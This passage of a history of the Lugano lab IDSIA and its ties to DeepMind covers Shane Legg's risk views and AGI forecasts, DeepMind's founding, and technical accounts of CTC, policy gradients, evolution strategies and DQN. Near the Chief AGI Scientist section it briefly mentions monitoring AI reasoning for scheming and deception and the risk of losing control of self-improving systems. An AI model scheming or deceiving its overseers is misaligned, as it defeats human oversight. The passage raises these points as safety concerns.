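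Legg seems to have taken the warning mostly from people outside Lugano. Besides Good, he credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, the astronomer Martin Rees and the computer scientist Bill Joy. He called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, perhaps the premier organisation in the field. He pointed readers to the work of its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, but noted that none of it had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a 10,000-dollar prize when he finished his doctorate, according to the events site Lecture List.

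The theory developed in Lugano gave people who were already worried about superintelligence a precise definition of one to work with. It contributed to thinking about risk, but it was not what first raised the concern. The Singularity Institute put one of Hutter's texts on its list of core readings, and Legg mentions Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, who was investigating whether AIXI could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines.

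### Three views from the same institute

If working at IDSIA had led people to a particular view of the danger, Legg's two advisors should have shared his. Neither quite did.

Hutter's 2012 paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* is mainly about what "intelligence explosion" could mean. He separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If simulated people live in a simulated world and both run on faster and faster computers, the people inside notice nothing, because their thoughts and their world speed up together. Outside observers see events speed up until they can no longer follow them. No one has necessarily become more intelligent. Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. His own theory suggests that it does, since no agent can score higher than AIXI on the universal measure. He discusses the value of life in a world where minds are easy to copy, but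 says much less about how to prevent a disaster. His 2024 keynote on safety suggests that the subject has since become more important to him.

Schmidhuber is the most relaxed of the three. In a 2017 interview with the *Guardian* he predicted that superintelligent machines would pay about as much attention to people as people pay to ants. He found this reassuring, because humans have no interest in exterminating ants and he expected the machines to be mainly interested in one another. But people often destroy ants' nests, usually to build something there, and the machines' indifference would do little to protect people if both needed the same land or energy. Schmidhuber answers that most of the resources are in space and that the machines will go there, which may be true in the long run but would not help much in the first few years.

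### London, Hassabis and the founding of DeepMind

Legg had moved to the Gatsby Unit at University College London by October 2009, when he gave a public talk at Birkbeck College. The notice for the talk, *machine super intelligence 31st october* (2009), lists Solomonoff induction, AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, whether we can learn anything from the brain that is useful for building an AI, and whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. He was presenting his Lugano work along with the neuroscience he had gone to London to learn.

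Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had just finished a doctorate in neuroscience, at the Gatsby Unit. Both wanted to build general AI, and they decided a company could raise money and hire people faster than a university group. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family.

The Singularity Institute, which had been warning about superintelligence, also helped DeepMind indirectly. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at its 2010 conference, where they got to know the investor Peter Thiel, who provided much of DeepMind's early funding. Legg had named Thiel in his Lugano thesis as one of the speakers at the institute's 2007 conference.

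### Who invented "AGI"

Legg helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" before he went to Lugano. Around 2000 he worked in New York for Webmind, a company run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. A year or two later Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of essays on machines with broad abilities, and Legg suggested adding "general" to "artificial intelligence". The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Neither knew that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud's is the earliest known use, but the term spread through Goertzel's book and the conferences that followed.

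### Forecasts, from 2001 to 2011

Legg's best-known forecast also predates his time in Lugano. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed it around 2001 after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades.

In June 2011, as a co-founder of DeepMind, Legg answered a standard set of questions for the community blog LessWrong, in an interview listed in *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching that level, he said it might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. These answers are much blunter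 than anything in his thesis.

He was also sceptical about proving an AI safe before building it. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he thought it was hard to prove something safe when nobody understood it. This view is consistent with chapter 5 of his thesis, though he did not cite it.

At the end of 2011 Legg left unchanged his forecast, which assumed no disaster like a nuclear war. He described it as a skewed distribution with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, which implies even odds by about 2027. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve simple problems it had not seen before. By the end of 2019 separate systems could do most of these things, but none combined them all. Legg was right about the direction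 but a few years early. DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022, when one network captioned images, chatted, played video games and controlled a robot arm.

### Chief AGI Scientist

Legg is now Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. On 16 September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI and its effects on society. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg is its managing editor and one of its three directors, alongside Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. The directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They acknowledge that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but expect this to change soon, and they list loss of control over self-improving systems among the dangers. Interviewed about the launch by Curi (2026) in *Google, DeepMind launch institute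 to explore AGI*, Legg emphasised that science is an international effort, wherever a breakthrough happens.

In one of the first essays on the DeepMind Institute's site, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep an AI's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Legg's 2008 thesis contained no practical proposal of this kind. The institute says its essays express their authors' views, not Google's official position.

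Legg gave his own views to the *Financial Times* at the time of the launch. He warned that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, Constantin reported, and said a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of the most advanced models without pausing was "worth considering". Legg had made the same argument in his 2008 thesis, when he wanted people to start preparing for a remote possibility. By 2026 he was worried that the preparations were falling behind.

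He also rejected the claim that AGI had already arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had declared that the AGI era had begun after the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed. According to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Legg replied that in his view Astra did not even meet OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

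Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. It doesn't have to write a great symphony or prove a major theorem, because the average person can't do those things. Today's best models can prove major theorems, but Legg doesn't count them as minimal AGI because they still fail at some things that most people find easy.

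## Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul: learning methods taken to DeepMind

Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul worked in Lugano on learning methods that, unlike Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, ran on ordinary computers. Some of these methods are still in use. But DeepMind's first famous result, a program that learned to play Atari games, used almost none of them, even though Graves and Wierstra co-wrote the paper.

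### Transcribing speech without marking the boundaries

In 2006, Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method for training recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. Before CTC, training these networks to recognize speech required someone to mark where each sound in a word like "cat" ended and the next began, or a separate statistical model to find those boundaries. CTC made it possible to train them on unmarked recordings.

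At each time step, the network gives a probability to every possible label and to one extra symbol, the blank, which means "no label here". A path is a choice of one symbol for each step, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. The method turns a path into a transcription by merging any symbol that repeats in consecutive steps, then deleting the blanks. The probability of a transcription is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that produce it.

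Suppose the only labels are a and b, the recording lasts three steps and the correct transcription is "ab". Five paths produce it: aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab, where the dash is the blank. If all three symbols are equally likely at every step, each of the 27 possible paths has a probability of 1/27, so "ab" has a total probability of 5/27. Training changes the connections to raise that total, no matter which of the five paths becomes more likely. Repeated labels are merged before blanks are deleted, so a double letter needs a blank in the middle, and only a–a produces "aa" in three steps.

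Real recordings have too many paths to list. In the 2006 experiment, a three-second sentence took about 600 steps, with 62 symbols possible at each. The program therefore moves through the recording step by step, and for each position in the correct transcription it keeps a running total of the probability of all paths that have reached that position. A similar pass backwards from the end calculates the remaining values needed for training.

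Reading the output of a trained network is harder, because the most likely path may not give the most likely transcription. If the blank has a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" has 0.4 at each of two steps, the most likely path is two blanks, at 0.36, which gives an empty transcription. But the other three paths all give "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.64. Graves and his co-authors tested a quick method that follows the most likely path and a slower one that searches among transcriptions.

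They used TIMIT, a standard collection of English sentences read aloud, with 4,620 recordings for training and 1,680 for testing. The task was to transcribe each recording as a sequence of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the result, divided by the length of the correct sequence. The main competing method was the hidden Markov model, the standard statistical model in speech recognition at the time.

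| System | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 35.2% |
| Recurrent network with hidden Markov model | 33.8% |
| The same, giving short and long phonemes equal weight | 31.6% |
| CTC, likeliest path | 31.5% |
| CTC, search among transcriptions | 30.5% |

CTC beat the best combined system by about one percentage point, and with the quick method the difference was not statistically significant. The better argument for CTC was that it needed only one network, with no second model or special weighting. One weakness was that it does not explicitly model how labels depend on each other, such as which letters tend to follow others.

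Graves and Schmidhuber then applied the method to images of handwriting. In 2008, although neither could read Arabic, they reported 91.4% accuracy on data from an Arabic handwriting competition that had already ended. The winner had scored 87.2%. In 2009 Graves's networks won three contests, for French, Arabic and Farsi handwriting. Schmidhuber called them the first recurrent networks to win competitions, in answers from March 2015 collected in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. According to USI, by 2014 he counted nine prizes for his group's methods since 2009, but that total covers visual recognition in general, not just Graves's work.

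### Learning from reward with a memory

Wierstra's networks learned from reward alone, without the correct answers that CTC requires, even in tasks that require memory. In the T-maze, a common test, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and must remember it to choose which way to turn at the far end, where the signal is no longer visible.

In Wierstra's method, recurrent policy gradients, a network with long short-term memory (LSTM) gives a probability to each action and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities. After each attempt, the method changes the network's connections in the direction

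(R − b) · Σ ∇ log π(a | h)

where π(a | h) is the probability the network gave to the action a that the agent took after the history h, and the sum runs over all the steps. R is the total reward, b is a typical reward for comparison, and ∇ is the direction of change in the connections that increases what follows it fastest. An attempt that goes better than usual makes its actions more likely, and a worse one makes them less likely. The calculation also runs backwards through the network's memory, so it can strengthen the connections that stored the signal as well as those that made the turn.

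The American computer scientist Ronald Williams published the basic rule in 1992. Wierstra and his co-authors combined it with LSTM and tested it on the T-maze, on balancing a pole without data on its speed, and on a simulated racing car. The estimates are noisy, because a lucky attempt strengthens its bad actions along with the good ones.

### Evolution with a sense of direction

Wierstra and Schaul also worked on natural evolution strategies, which treat a network as a black box. The method tests different settings of the network's adjustable numbers and uses only the final scores, not individual actions. It draws these settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then adjusts the distribution's centre and spread to raise the expected score.

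Suppose the search adjusts a single number and draws candidates around a centre μ with spread σ. A candidate z with score f then contributes f · (z − μ)/σ² to the ordinary gradient for μ. As the search nears a good solution, σ becomes small and the steps can become too large. For example, if σ is 0.1 and the method tries two candidates, one spread above the centre and one spread below, with scores of 1 and 0, the average gradient is 5. A full step would move the centre by fifty times the spread. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution of candidates, which here means multiplying the ordinary gradient by σ². This shortens the step to 0.05, or half the spread.

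With many adjustable numbers, the correction requires inverting a large matrix. In *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies*, Sun, Schaul and colleagues (2012) found a fast way to invert the exact matrix and a way to update the set of candidates with very few new trials. They tested the method on mathematical functions with one or several optima and described the results as competitive. The group also used natural evolution strategies to train networks to balance poles.

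The method's most visible later use was at OpenAI. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites the Lugano work and uses a simpler related method that adjusts only the centre of the distribution. This method achieved competitive results on most Atari games after an hour of training on hundreds of processors.

### Seven Atari games

DeepMind had done this four years earlier by a different method. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a network trained to play seven games from the screen image and the score. Graves and Wierstra wrote it with Volodymyr Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu, David Silver, Ioannis Antonoglou and Martin Riedmiller.

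Their program, the deep Q-network or DQN, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. It learns by moving each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, the target is 10.9.

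Earlier attempts to combine this method with neural networks had often been unstable. Successive frames of a game look almost the same, and the player's current preferences determine what it sees next. DQN therefore stores its last million frames of experience and trains on random batches of 32, a technique called experience replay.

DQN receives the last four frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to detect patterns wherever they occur, and it has one output for each possible action. It used every fourth frame in all games except Space Invaders, where it used every third because the blinking lasers would otherwise have been invisible. The other settings were the same for every game. During training, every gain in points counted as 1 and every loss as −1, which made learning easier but hid the difference between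 large and small rewards.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier reinforcement learning | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

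DQN beat the human expert on three games. It also beat the earlier reinforcement learning methods on all seven, even though those methods used hand-designed image processing. The abstract claims only six because an evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector did better at Space Invaders. The paper calls DQN's Beam Rider score close to human, which is generous because it was 55% of the expert's. On Seaquest, which requires longer plans, DQN scored 6% of the expert's total.

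Almost none of DQN's design came from Lugano. Christopher Watkins developed Q-learning in Cambridge in the 1980s, and Long-Ji Lin used experience replay to train robots in the early 1990s. Convolutional networks go back to Kunihiko Fukushima and Yann LeCun. Riedmiller had published the most similar earlier method in 2005, and the code for running the filters on graphics chips came from Toronto. None of the 26 references in "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" is to work done at IDSIA. The closest is to a speech recogniser that Graves built in Toronto, cited as one of deep learning's successes. The Lugano group specialised in memory, but DQN could not remember anything beyond its last four frames. Graves and Wierstra no doubt contributed expertise, but the paper doesn't record who did what.

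The approach remained in use. According to Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), a later version beat previous methods on 43 of 49 games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set.

### What the three did next

The influence of Lugano is easier to see in some of the later work. In 2014 Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka published the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory that it learns to read and write. In one version the network was an LSTM. After training on copying sequences of up to 20 items, it could copy much longer ones. LSTM kept information inside the network, and this design moved the storage outside. Graves also co-wrote the 2016 paper on A3C, a DeepMind agent closely related to recurrent policy gradients. One version of A3C trained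 an LSTM with a policy gradient.

Wierstra turned to generative models, which learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. With Danilo Rezende and Shakir Mohamed, he published a way to train networks that contain random numbers. Training them requires the gradient of an average over random draws, which was also the central problem in natural evolution strategies. Those strategies treated the score as a black box, so they could only compare the scores of different draws. In a generative model, every calculation after the draw is known. If we write the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard random noise, we can calculate directly how a small change in μ or σ affects the result, which makes the gradient estimates much less noisy. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam found the same method independently.

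Schaul improved DQN with prioritised replay, which he published in 2015 with colleagues including Silver. The program replays an experience more often if its prediction was further off. This did better than the original random replay on 41 of 49 games. Mnih and colleagues had already suggested something similar in 2013, citing work from 1993, so the method probably owes more to this earlier work than to Lugano. But it does resemble Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, in which an agent seeks out the experiences that most improve its predictions.

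### The racing car and the dispute over credit

When a longer version of the Atari work appeared in *Nature* in 2015, Schmidhuber publicly objected that it overlooked earlier research. His main example was a racing controller from IDSIA that had learned to drive from video. In *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013) evolved networks with over a million connection strengths to steer a simulated car from the driver's view. Evolving each connection strength separately was not feasible, so they described the whole set with far fewer wave-like components, much as image compression does, and evolved those.

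They presented this work in July 2013, and had presented an earlier version, *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS*, in May. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* came out in December and claimed "the first deep learning model" to learn control from such high-dimensional input by reinforcement learning. In *On Learning to Think* (2015), Schmidhuber wrote that the racing networks had learned to drive from scratch.

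The racing controller learned from video before the Atari paper came out, but it is less clear that this was deep learning. When Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez later added a deep convolutional network to the controller, they called it the first use of deep learning in evolutionary reinforcement learning, which implies that the 2013 version was not deep. DQN also learned by gradient descent, and it used nearly identical settings for seven games. Still, since Mnih and colleagues discussed an evolutionary method for Atari, they should have mentioned the racing controller too.

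DeepMind does not appear to have answered Schmidhuber publicly in any detail. An outside survey, *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), credits DQN as the first to show "convincingly" that agents could learn from raw, high-dimensional observations and reward alone, which seems fair. Schmidhuber remained on good enough terms with the company to joke, according to FastML, that it had become "some sort of retirement home for my former students".

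### Alberta and Toronto

Other universities supplied more people to DeepMind than Lugano did. When DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017, it said that nearly a dozen University of Alberta graduates were on its staff. In 2014, USI had named four people from Lugano. The gap is large, although the dates differ and both announcements were partly publicity.

Alberta also mattered more for reinforcement learning, DeepMind's main subject. Rich Sutton, a professor there and a pioneer of the field, became DeepMind's first adviser in 2010. Silver, who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, took his doctorate at Alberta, and his teammates Aja Huang and Marc Lanctot also studied there, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Goes to Alberta For First International Lab*. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, describes Alberta alumni as DeepMind's "reinforcement learning core". The Atari test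 platform also came from Alberta. Joel Veness, who helped create it, had worked with Hutter on the practical version of AIXI.

Toronto's contribution to DeepMind was in deep learning. Mnih, the Atari paper's first author, completed his doctorate there in 2013, and Graves did part of his postdoctoral work there under Hinton. Lugano's contribution came earlier, through one of DeepMind's founders and Wierstra, an early recruit.

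### The three researchers and CTC today

After leaving DeepMind, Graves worked again with people from Lugano. In 2023 he and Gomez, a co-author of the CTC paper, published a new kind of generative model at NNAISENSE, the company where Schmidhuber was chief scientist. Graves later moved to InstaDeep, an AI company owned by BioNTech, where he worked on applying the model to proteins. Schaul was still at DeepMind in late 2024, when he published a paper on how AI systems might improve themselves through language games. Wierstra stayed at DeepMind for much of the 2010s, but his current position is less clear.

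CTC had its greatest success outside DeepMind. The Chinese company Baidu used it for speech recognition in 2014, and Google followed in 2015. By 2017 it was helping to recognise speech on over two billion Android phones, according to Schmidhuber's university profile. Graves had meanwhile designed a successor, the transducer, which addresses CTC's main weakness by taking into account the labels produced so far. Many recognisers now use the transducer or other newer designs, but CTC remains in use because it is simple and fast. In November 2025 Meta released speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, with CTC as one of two methods of producing the text. In March 2026 an automated ranking by Paper Digest listed the CTC paper as the second most influential from its 2006 conference.
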